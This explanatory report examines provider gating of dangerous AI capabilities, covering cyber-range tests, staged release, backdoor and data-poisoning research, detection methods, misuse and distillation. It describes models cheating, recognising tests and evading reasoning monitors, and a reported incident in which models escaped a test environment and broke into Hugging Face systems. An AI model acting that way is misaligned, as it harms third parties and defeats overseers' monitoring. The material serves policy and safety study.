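# The spread of dangerous AI capabilities and the limits of early control by providers

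## What is early provider control, and what is it meant to prevent?

Under early provider control, the organisation that trained a dangerous AI model tests it, limits who may use it, or withholds it, before the people it could harm know what it can do. The idea applies to any ability that could cause large-scale damage, though most measurements so far concern hacking.

On 7 April 2026, the American company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a large language model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried it on a cyber range, a simulated computer network used to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. This range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model finished in three of ten attempts. No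 model had finished before. Outsiders could use Mythos Preview only through an interface that Anthropic controlled.

On 16 July the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, at first also as a service. AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran it on the same range. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it finished the range in one of ten attempts and that its safeguards did not stop it from trying. Moonshot then let anyone download the model, under a licence that, as TechInformed reported, lets people use, modify and redistribute it. Kimi K3 was much weaker than the best closed models, reaching step 17 on average against 28.5 for the leading American ones. Still, no tested model had shown this ability before April, and about four months later anyone could download a model that had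 it.

### Terms

Moonshot published the model's weights, the roughly 2.8 trillion numbers set during training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Outsiders can use a closed model only through an interface, or API, run by the provider or its partners. The provider is the organisation that trains a model and decides whether and how others may use it. Downstream users include firms that build products on the model, people who type questions into it, and anyone exposed to other people's use of it, such as a hospital whose network an attacker is probing with it.

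A dangerous capability is an ability that could materially help someone cause large-scale harm. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) gives as examples enabling a non-expert to make biological or chemical weapons, mass-producing tailored disinformation, hacking on a catastrophic scale, and evading human control by deception. The broader term "dangerous functionality" also covers harmful behaviour hidden in a model. For example, a coding assistant might write sound code until a request contains a certain phrase, then insert a flaw. The provider may be responsible for such behaviour, which harms the user, so relying on the provider to prevent it is little help.

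### Forms of gating

Gating is the provider's control over release and access. It comes in degrees, here from the loosest to the strictest.

| Form | What the provider does | What remains once the weights are public |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Measures what the model can do, then decides how to release it | The knowledge, but no control |
| Staged release | Puts out weaker versions first, or a hosted version before the weights | The time already gained |
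| Monitored API | Admits the public, filters requests, watches use, bans accounts | Nothing, for copies that run elsewhere |
| Vetted users only | Admits people or organisations it has checked | Nothing |
| No release | Keeps the model in-house | Nothing; a leak or a theft has the same effect |

Providers can combine these controls. In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The public version, Fable 5, passes questions on cybersecurity and biology to a different model, while Mythos 5 was released without some of those safeguards. Anthropic limits access to a later version to vetted organisations, according to its page *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

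Few of these controls still work once the weights are published. Monitoring, filters and bans all depend on controlling access, as AISI explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. Trained refusals remain because they are part of the weights, but whoever has the weights can often remove them with further training. When the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers got past the refusals without retraining by asking again a few times. The licence also still applies, but it is of little use against people who are planning a crime.

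Staged release can fail if a model's weights leak before the developer plans to publish them. In 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service and planned to publish the weights later, but *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that they leaked after 12 days.

### Where the idea comes from

The best-known early attempt is OpenAI's release of GPT-2 in 2019, which Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) describe from the inside in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*. GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs, and OpenAI worried that people would use it for fake news, impersonation by email and automated abuse on social media. OpenAI therefore released the model in four sizes, starting with the smallest, with 124 million parameters (roughly, weights), in February. Larger versions followed in May and August, and the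 full version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came nine months after the first. The delay let OpenAI study each size before releasing the next and gave everyone else time to adapt. OpenAI also gave four research organisations early access, under a legal agreement or through a secure interface, to study misuse, bias and the detection of machine-written text.

OpenAI also watched public forums for signs of misuse. It found some discussion, mostly among people with little grasp of the technology, and no serious attempts, though it admitted that it could not see what governments or skilled criminal groups were doing. Meanwhile, a student in Munich replicated GPT-2 but decided against publishing after talking to researchers, and another group published a similar model, partly to show that it could be done. By the end, Solaiman and colleagues accepted that secrecy was no longer a workable strategy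 because motivated actors could reproduce the results. It is hard to say whether the nine-month delay did any good, since the lack of visible misuse could equally mean that the delay worked or that the danger was never large.

In *Structured Access*, Shevlane (2022) thought that the release of GPT-2 was the wrong example to follow. A model is both information that people can copy and a tool that they can use, so a provider who releases the information also allows every use of the tool. The provider cannot release just enough of the information to allow good uses but not bad ones. Microsoft researchers had tried to do this with a chatbot called DialoGPT by publishing the model without the code that makes it produce text. Users could do nothing with the model as published, but if they found substitute code online, they could use it for anything.

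Shevlane's alternative was to let people use the model under two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may do what with the model. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or copying it to escape the use controls. Both are far easier to enforce on the provider's servers, where the provider can monitor what users do, change the rules and withdraw an ability that turns out to be harmful.

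One objection is that this concentrates power in AI companies. Shevlane replied that governments or independent bodies could set the rules of access. That depends on such rules existing, and in February 2026 the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) still described most risk management in the industry as voluntary. Shevlane also argued that free downloads spread power less than they seem to, because each user can use the model as they like but has no say over how anyone else uses it.

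Anderljung and colleagues used these concerns to argue for regulation, citing three problems. The unexpected capabilities problem is that dangerous abilities can arise unpredictably and go unnoticed, in development and after release. A model's overall performance tends to improve smoothly with scale, but particular abilities can improve suddenly (they acknowledge that this is disputed), and nobody can test for every task. The deployment safety problem is that users find ways around safeguards, and that the same request may be harmless or harmful depending on context the provider cannot see. The proliferation problem is that capabilities spread fast. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one is cheap, so many more people can misuse a model than could build it. Their clearest example is Meta's LLaMA. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied,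 and within a week users had posted them on several websites.

The three problems make each other worse. A provider may not know what it has built, cannot fully control what people do with it, and may be unable to get it back. They proposed assessing risks before release, bringing in outside experts, and using the results to decide how to deploy the model, with options ranging from no restriction to no deployment. They did not expect companies to manage this by themselves and called for government intervention, though several of them worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft.

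### The argument, premise by premise

The case for gating that runs through these works comes down to this:

1. Some capabilities could cause very great harm if many people had them.
2. Downstream users cannot detect these capabilities in time to protect themselves.
3. Nobody can undo a release.
4. The provider can know about the capability first.
5. The provider can act on that knowledge.
6. Therefore the provider should gate the model before release.

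The claim that release is irreversible has the firmest support, as long as "release" means publishing weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) states that no one can roll back all copies of a downloaded model or make sure they receive safety updates, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as an international problem for the same reason. Release through a hosted service is reversible because the provider can switch the service off.

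The potential harm depends on the field. The evidence on hacking has grown stronger within a single year. AISI's earlier test range, The Last Ones, had no active defenders, started the model inside the network and did not penalise it for setting off alarms, so AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target. Its later range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, solved it in every completed run. The claim is weaker for biology. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a model would meaningfully help novices develop weapons, which is much weaker than showing that it would. In both fields, what matters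 is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with existing models and tools.

Some outsiders can detect a dangerous model in time. AISI and CAISI published their findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. But these are government institutes that used purpose-built tests to look for a type of danger they already knew about. An ordinary hospital or software firm has no such tests. Better evidence on whether downstream users can detect danger in time would come from abilities that nobody was looking for, and from experiments in which researchers plant hidden behaviour in a model and see whether others can find it.

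I expect problems with the claim that the provider can know first, and some of them come from the same paper that argues for gating.

Anderljung and colleagues note that users have repeatedly gotten more out of models than their developers expected, for instance by telling a model to reason step by step, and that years after GPT-3's release, one user found a nonsense string that made it malfunction. If people learn what a model can do through wide use, testing before release will miss things. Bengio and colleagues add that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use, so testing could fail to reveal a dangerous ability. These problems weaken the case for relying on tests alone and arguably strengthen the case for staged release, in which a small group of users can find surprises before the model is released more widely.

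A provider can control only its own model. Within a month of the Mythos announcement, AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could finish The Last Ones in two of ten attempts, a result covered in Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026). The argument for early control therefore depends on other providers not releasing something equivalent soon, an assumption its supporters often leave unstated. It also assumes that the benefits of gating outweigh its drawbacks, which are real because open weights let people run a model privately, adapt it, and do safety research that an API does not allow.

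### Three different goals

People who disagree about gating are often talking about different goals. One goal is to permanently prevent a capability from spreading. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) ends with the rule that a provider must not release a model at all if it cannot do so safely. The rule is clear enough for one company's model, but it can keep a capability out of the world only if every provider able to build such a model follows it indefinitely and nobody steals or leaks the weights.

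A more modest goal is delay. The provider assumes that the capability will spread and tries to give others time to prepare, a period that the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer. A longer delay helps more, but only if defenders use it to make repairs.

The remaining goal is to reduce harm while the capability is spreading or after it has spread. Filters, monitoring and account bans can reduce harm by the provider's own customers even when a comparable model is available elsewhere. They stop careless and opportunistic misuse, and they may force a determined attacker to switch to a weaker or less convenient tool. Their success is measured by how many attacks they prevent or make harder, and the release date of an open-weight rival is not enough to judge it.

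The same event can therefore count as failure or success, depending on the goal. In *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), AISI found that Moonshot's next model, whose weights were released in November 2026, matched June's restricted Mythos 5 on three new ranges. *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026) reports that on one of these ranges, the downloadable model completed the attack in three of ten attempts and the restricted model in two of ten. This was a failure for anyone who hoped to keep that level of hacking ability out of general circulation, but anyone who wanted time gained about five months.

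## Why might downstream users not notice a dangerous capability in time?

People who want to protect themselves from an AI model may need to find out whether it can do something dangerous, such as break into a company's network; whether it contains a hidden behaviour; and whether someone is using it to cause harm. Measuring a capability requires access to the model and a good test. Hidden behaviours are easier to find with access to the model's weights. Spotting misuse requires seeing either what the model's users are doing or what reaches their victims.

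### Capabilities that a quick test misses

Elicitation is the effort to bring out the most a model can do, through prompts, tools or further training. Passing a test shows that a model has the ability, but a model that has it may still fail because the tester prompted it badly, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. A quick test therefore gives only a lower bound on what the model can do.

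Testers can miss an ability by chance. Kimi K3 finished The Last Ones in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate was 10%, a single attempt would fail 90% of the time, and ten attempts would all fail about 35% of the time (0.9 to the power of 10). A tester would need 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one success. An attacker who can easily retry could still use the ability, because they need to succeed only once.

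*Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, points out that results also depend on the prompts, the tools, the time allowed and the user's skill. A language model on its own only produces text. If someone connects it to a program that runs its commands and returns the results, it can try an attack, read the error message and try something else. More computing power also helps, for example by letting models work through intermediate steps before they answer. Bengio and colleagues describe especially large gains from this on complex problems in mathematics, software and science. A well-funded user may therefore get results that a tester on a small budget did not.

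A model's abilities can also grow after release. Anyone with the weights can fine-tune the model, that is, continue its training on a smaller set of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which fine-tuning brought out harmful abilities in models that were relatively safe as published. The paper calls for testers to modify a model as an attacker would before they measure it. Even then, testers can try only some of the modifications that others might make later.

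In biology, a test can instead overstate the danger. CSIS describes a study in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. But a laboratory trial with 153 participants found that models from mid-2025 made no significant difference to whether people completed multistage work. A model may be better at a written task than the test shows and still add little to the danger, because causing harm also requires materials and practical skill. Hacking has fewer such obstacles, since the whole attack can take place on computers.

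Few downstream users can put this much effort into testing. Most will probably learn of a new hacking ability from someone else's published results or from an attack.

### Hidden behaviours

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a particular input, called the trigger, switches on. The organisation that trains the model can plant one, and so can an outsider who tampers with the training data or uploads an altered copy of a published model.

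The most pessimistic result concerns a dishonest trainer. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier, a program that approves or rejects loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's tests, but the company keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to work out how to change a few digits in any application so that the classifier approves it, and could sell this service to applicants.

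A backdoor in a classifier is undetectable if no efficient test can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one meaningfully better than guessing. A test is efficient if its running time does not become impractically long as the classifier gets larger. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that such backdoors exist in two settings, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

In one setting, a bank can run a company's classifier but cannot look inside it. The company adds a check for a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. An input with a valid signature changes the classifier's output. To find such an input without the key, the bank would have to forge a signature. The company can add this check to any classifier.

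In the harder setting, the bank has all the weights and the training data. The company uses the agreed training method on the agreed data and cheats only when it chooses the random numbers that training starts from. The bank would have to solve a problem that cryptographers believe is infeasible to tell the rigged numbers from truly random ones. The proof covers only certain simple classifiers, including networks with a single hidden layer.

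*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) shows that in one of the 2022 constructions, an attacker without the key can efficiently do better than the company can with it. The key therefore gives no advantage, though the backdoor is still hard to detect. The paper also presents a stronger backdoor for some deeper networks, which lets the trainer find very different inputs that the model treats as nearly identical. If the first layer compresses *n* input numbers into *m*, no test for this backdoor can beat guessing by more than roughly √(*m*/*n*), ignoring logarithmic factors, even with unlimited computing power.

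That version needs a fixed, random first layer and strict limits on how the other layers behave, so it does not describe today's chatbots. Bogdanov and colleagues also discuss an extension to some language models, but it relies on a way of scrambling programs that is far from practical. The theorems rule out a general inspection method that could certify any model as clean, but some backdoors may still be easy to find, and a user may be able to disrupt one without finding it. For example, Goldwasser and colleagues showed that adding random noise to the inputs can help, though an attacker who knows what noise to expect can plan around it.

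These results assume a dishonest trainer, but in data poisoning the provider may be a victim. Much of a language model's training text comes from the public web, where anyone can post. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much poisoned text an attacker would need. The team, from Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish.

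Models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger and otherwise behaved normally when their training data included 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100. The number needed stayed about the same even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Earlier studies had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison.

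The team found a similar pattern when it fine-tuned an existing 8-billion-parameter model to obey harmful requests if a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the team increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

However, making a model produce gibberish is an easy goal for an attacker. Anthropic says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more harmful behaviours, such as writing flawed code. The team did not test whether backdoors planted at the start of training survive the safety training that normally follows, and further training on clean text weakened one of them. An attacker must also get the documents into the training set. The study is good evidence that a huge training set does not dilute the effect of poisoned documents, but weak evidence that someone could sabotage a leading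 model this way.

#### Can anyone find them?

Goldwasser and colleagues thought that backdoors planted through poisoned data would probably be detectable, and Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) partly supports them. It describes a scanner that needs the weights but no prior knowledge of the trigger. Poisoned models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. With the right prompts, the scanner can get a model to reproduce fragments of those examples, sometimes including the trigger. It then ranks the fragments by how strongly they affect the model's internal workings and its output.

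*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that where the trigger produced a fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. The result is good, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Backdoors with more varied output, such as insecure code, were harder to reconstruct. The largest model tested had 14 billion parameters, and Kimi K3 is about 200 times that size.

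A broader test gave less encouraging results. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (*ToxScreen*, 2026) built about 800 backdoored models with up to 70 billion parameters. They assumed the defender has the weights and knows which bad behaviour to look for, but has neither the trigger nor the training data. Their most successful method tried about 24,000 short pieces of text, one at a time, and ranked them by how often each produced the behaviour. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 cases.

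But the researchers had put the trigger on the list. A real defender could not assume it was there, and if the trigger were a pair of items from the same list, there would be 576 million ordered pairs to try. Methods that searched without a list never found the trigger. They instead found jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards without using the backdoor. One type of backdoor had no trigger phrase, where the model became negative whenever a particular person came up. Hughes and colleagues did find indirect warning signs, such as a model being unusually easy to jailbreak or scoring oddly on a test of truthfulness.

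Some newer methods do not require finding the exact trigger. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) reports that light retraining on a small, fixed set of examples can expose a hidden behaviour. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that found phrases close to a known trigger without activating the backdoor. Questioning the model can also work. For *AuditBench* (2026), researchers trained 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as secret loyalty to a country, that the models do not disclose when asked directly. An AI investigator did best with tools that only question the model, though its success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour.

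In all these experiments, researchers planted the behaviour themselves and knew what counted as finding it. Someone who downloads a model has a harder job. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) points out that they usually cannot inspect the training data or compare the model with the original weights, so they can only try prompts and read the answers.

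A model's replies to users may look normal even when it is doing something dangerous. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned an open-weight agent, a model that can use software tools, to send data to an outsider whenever the system date was in 2026. The user got the same reply whether or not the agent sent the data. A firm that tested this agent with a 2025 date and read only its replies would have approved it. Logging every action the agent took could have revealed the transfer once the date was in 2026. For most companies, monitoring what a model does is probably more realistic than searching its weights.

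### Misuse

On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned ChatGPT accounts behind two influence campaigns, one Russian and one Iranian. The Russian operators appeared to control a fake research centre in Latin America, the Social Research Center, through an invented person. Much of their work aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region. The centre's local staff did real research, apparently without knowing that they were working for Russians (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). The Iranian operators used ChatGPT to edit and pitch nearly 100 articles, which real news outlets published under the names of fake journalists (CNA, 2026, *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*).

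The staff and editors missed a deception rather than a new AI capability, since ChatGPT's ability to write and edit articles was already well known. An editor could have exposed a fake journalist with a video call, whichever model had polished the text, but nobody could have seen the whole campaign from a single well-written article.

OpenAI could see more because it had access to the accounts. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors, as NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) describes, and those reports exposed campaigns that nobody had previously linked to Russia. But in most cases OpenAI did not see the operators making the campaign material itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI had already warned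 in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) that such groups may use several models at different stages of their work.

If the operators had run an open-weight model on their own computers, neither OpenAI nor the company that trained the model would have seen any accounts, prompts or reports to superiors. If they had rented computers to run it, the rental firm might have had some records. Otherwise, investigators would have had to start from the published articles, emails, websites and social media accounts, without the operators' own description of what they were doing. The operators would have lost little by switching, because writing progress reports does not require the best model available, and the Russian operators were already hiding their location to reach ChatGPT, which OpenAI does not offer in Russia.

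The provider of a closed model can therefore see misuse that the victims cannot, but only while the people responsible keep using its service. Even then, the provider may not notice the misuse early. The Russian operators claimed to have sent one of their fake emails in May. OpenAI published its report in October, though it may have noticed the operators well before then.

### What providers miss

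Providers also miss problems in their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to its closed model GPT-4o. Casper and colleagues report that outside evaluators then found that the updated model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and that OpenAI went back to the previous version. The evaluators found this fault without the weights, but outsiders who have the weights can also retrain a model, examine its internal workings and run tools like Microsoft's scanner, which cannot check a model available only through an API. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek R1, whose release let independent researchers do safety research on a nearly state-of-the-art model.

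A model's behaviour can also mislead testers inside or outside the provider. A model might score low on work it can do but is unwilling to do. Transformer, an AI newsletter, reported that the evaluator Apollo Research learned less from its tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra because the model often recognised that it was being tested. OpenAI also found that the model could evade monitors that read its written reasoning, though mostly in tests that told it to try.

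The most serious failure happened during an internal test of hacking ability. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from the test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, to get information that would help them cheat. According to a timeline cited by CSIS, weeks earlier models in training had used shared infrastructure to coordinate cheating. OpenAI noticed only after this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate weaknesses and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their communication channel. Restricting customers' access would not have protected Hugging Face, because no customer was involved.

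Most people exposed to a model cannot detect a dangerous capability in time, but well-equipped outside testers sometimes can. The provider can look first, since nobody else can test a model before release without the provider's permission. Its chance of finding the danger depends on how thoroughly it looks and whether it knows what to look for.

| Who | A dangerous capability | A hidden behaviour | Misuse |
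|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Before release, if its tests draw the ability out | Before release, though it can miss poisoned data or plant the behaviour itself | During use, but only on its own service |
| Outside tester with API access | Once the provider grants access | From the model's answers and actions only | Little or nothing |
| Outside tester with the weights | Once it has the weights, including after further training | Once it has the weights, most reliably for simple backdoors | Little or nothing |
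| Firm that uses the model | Usually when someone else publishes a finding | When the behaviour occurs, if the firm logs the model's actions | Within its own systems |
| Person or organisation exposed to others' use | From published findings or an attack | Rarely | When an attack or a deception reaches them, if they recognise it |

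## How does a capability spread beyond the provider that first built it?

A capability can spread by six routes. The recipient may get the model itself, only access to it, or a different model with similar abilities. A control that blocks one route may not block the others.

| Route | What the recipient gets | What it costs | What could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | A copy to run, alter and keep | Nothing for the download, then the computers to run it | The decision not to publish |
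| API access under a false purpose | Use of the model until the provider closes the account | Usage fees and the effort of hiding | Identity checks, monitoring, bans |
| Distillation | Another model with some of the same abilities | Many queries and some training | Limits on who may query the model, and how much |
| Theft or leak | The same as publication, perhaps in secret | A lot for the thief, little for anyone who gets the files later | The provider's security |
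| Independent development | A comparable model that owes the first provider nothing | Chips, data and skilled researchers | Nothing the first provider does, though governments can restrict chips |
| Improvement of a released model | More ability or fewer safeguards than the released version had | From almost nothing to a large training run | Not publishing the weights, or checks on fine-tuning through an API |

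### Published weights

Publishing a model's weights gives recipients the most capability for the least money. When Casper and colleagues wrote, people were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b more than 3 million times a month.

Running a model can cost much more than downloading it. Kimi K3's weights would fill about 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. A home computer's memory holds far less than that, so most users have to rent machines or pay a company that hosts the model. Some smaller models can run on a consumer graphics card. The best open models of this kind trailed the leading models by a year or less, according to *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress.

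Epoch AI has also tested what an attacker could do with a downloaded model. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the open-weight model GLM 5.3 wrote working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser, at about $1,000 each. An exploit is code that uses a flaw to attack a program. The model identified the flaws by studying repairs that had not yet reached users. This was a controlled test, but an attacker with the weights could try the same thing unseen on private machines.

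Providers often have commercial reasons to publish their models. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes Alibaba's free Qwen models as a way to bring customers to its cloud service. Moonshot's licence requires large hosting businesses to negotiate a separate agreement, and the company's income from paid API access has reportedly tripled since it released Kimi K3.

The only reliable way for a provider to control who gets a model is not to publish it, but governments could still make a published model harder to get. MacCarthy (2026) argues in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that a US ban on dangerous models could reach Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, driving those models underground. The reporter Tony Peng, whom MacCarthy quotes, objects that weights spread around the world in minutes and that a ban would stop only legitimate users. A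 ban would probably deter people who want an easy download, but it would do little against a group that has already saved the weights and owns the computers to run them.

### Access under a false purpose

Someone who uses a closed model through its API gets its abilities but not a copy of the model. They pay the usual fees and have to hide their identity or purpose. The Russian and Iranian operators used ChatGPT this way until OpenAI closed their accounts.

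Some businesses specialise in getting around providers' access restrictions. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude, its family of models, in China, but its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes proxy services that resell access there. One network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed suspicious requests with ordinary ones. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

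Anthropic responded by tightening its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups, which impostors exploited most often. Stricter checks also make it harder for honest security researchers to use a model's hacking ability, which they need to find and repair flaws.

Some providers also let customers fine-tune a closed model through the API. Casper and colleagues cite studies in which researchers used such services to bring out harmful behaviour. But the provider still holds the weights, so it can screen the training examples and switch off the altered model.

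### Distillation

In distillation, a developer collects a strong model's answers and trains a weaker model on them. The weaker model can acquire some of the same abilities with far less computing. Companies routinely do this with their own models. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the capabilities of the language model BERT and took about 3% as much computing to train. DistilBERT's makers had BERT's weights, however, while a rival that distils a closed model has only the answers it receives.

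On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges, each a prompt and its answer, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million of them to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said the three wanted to copy Claude's abilities in coding, using software tools and the reasoning that lets a model work on its own. DeepSeek's prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, which could then be used as training data.

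Anthropic said it had identified the companies with high confidence from internet addresses, technical records and details attached to the requests. Some of those details matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. In some cases, other companies had seen the same actors on their own services. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

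These details are specific enough to make the accusation credible, but Anthropic described its records without publishing them, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. The evidence of how much the companies gained is weaker. Anthropic says their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on American models, but the number of exchanges does not measure what a model learned from them. Anthropic also has a stake in the accusation, because it competes with these companies and supports US export controls on advanced chips. It argues that people who see Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed are overlooking distillation.

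Anthropic made the accusation six weeks before it announced Mythos Preview, so the exchanges it counted are not evidence that Moonshot copied Mythos Preview's hacking ability into Kimi K3. But they may have made Moonshot's models better at coding and using tools, which hacking also requires.

TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* reported that none of the three companies had responded publicly or answered requests for comment by publication. In Washington, the dispute became one about open models. MacCarthy writes that some administration officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open models in retaliation for the alleged distillation. After Moonshot released Kimi K3's weights, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". According to Sharma, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and more than 230 other companies and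 organisations signed a letter warning against broad restrictions. The industry campaign defended the value of open models, which is a separate question from whether the distillation took place.

A provider can make distillation harder by limiting how much each customer may ask, hiding the model's reasoning and looking for suspicious patterns. Distillation is hard to detect from a single prompt. In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which is an ordinary request until hundreds of coordinated accounts send tens of thousands of variations. If the provider admitted only vetted organisations, a distiller would have far fewer accounts to hide among. But a rival can still learn from whatever version the provider offers to the public.

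### Theft and leaks

A thief who copies a model's weights gets the same access as if the provider had published them, and the provider may not know. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as actors who might try to steal weights. Checking customers' identities does not stop someone who breaks into the provider's systems or an employee who passes the files on. Withholding a model may even make it a more attractive target, because there is no legitimate way to get it.

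A stolen model does not always spread widely. A government that steals one for its own use has strong reason to keep it secret. But a public leak, like that of Meta's LLaMA, has much the same effect as publishing the model.

### Independent development

A rival can also build a comparable model without taking anything from the first provider. Pilz and colleagues explain why this gets easier over time. They write the performance a developer can reach as *p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*)), where *i* is the money spent on computing for training, *f*ₕ converts money into calculations, and *f*ₐ converts calculations into performance. Better chips improve *f*ₕ and better training methods improve *f*ₐ, so the same spending buys more performance.

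Improvements in training efficiency have two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more actors can reach it. For example, training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same money buys better performance, including for developers who were already ahead.

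Suppose a model gains some dangerous ability when its performance passes a certain threshold. At first nobody can afford to train such a model. As training becomes more efficient, the biggest spender can afford it first, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the biggest spender's models perform well above the threshold, and it may have found another dangerous ability.

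The access effect limits how long gating can contain a capability. A provider can withhold its own model indefinitely, but other developers will eventually be able to afford to train an equivalent one. The first provider may even speed them up by announcing what its model can do, since rivals then know that the capability is achievable.

Because of the performance effect, the leading providers will usually encounter new dangerous abilities first, so close scrutiny of a few companies can give everyone else some warning. These providers can also use their stronger models for defence, for instance to find flaws in software before attackers with weaker models do.

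Whether a stronger model can defend against the misuse of weaker ones depends on the field. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very good protein model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a slightly weaker one. If the danger is loss of control, a stronger model may not be safe to use for defence. If a careful provider shelves a model it cannot control, falling costs still make it more likely that someone else will eventually build one.

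The leaders have been spending much more each year, whereas the simplest version of this account assumes that everyone's spending stays constant and that everyone benefits equally from better methods. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts the growth in compute spending at about fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Leaders have also become more secretive. OpenAI published details of GPT-2's design, data and methods in 2019 but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues thought that efficiency improvements now spread mainly when employees change companies.

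Secrecy and higher spending help leading providers stay ahead, while distillation and published weights help others catch up without paying the full cost of training.

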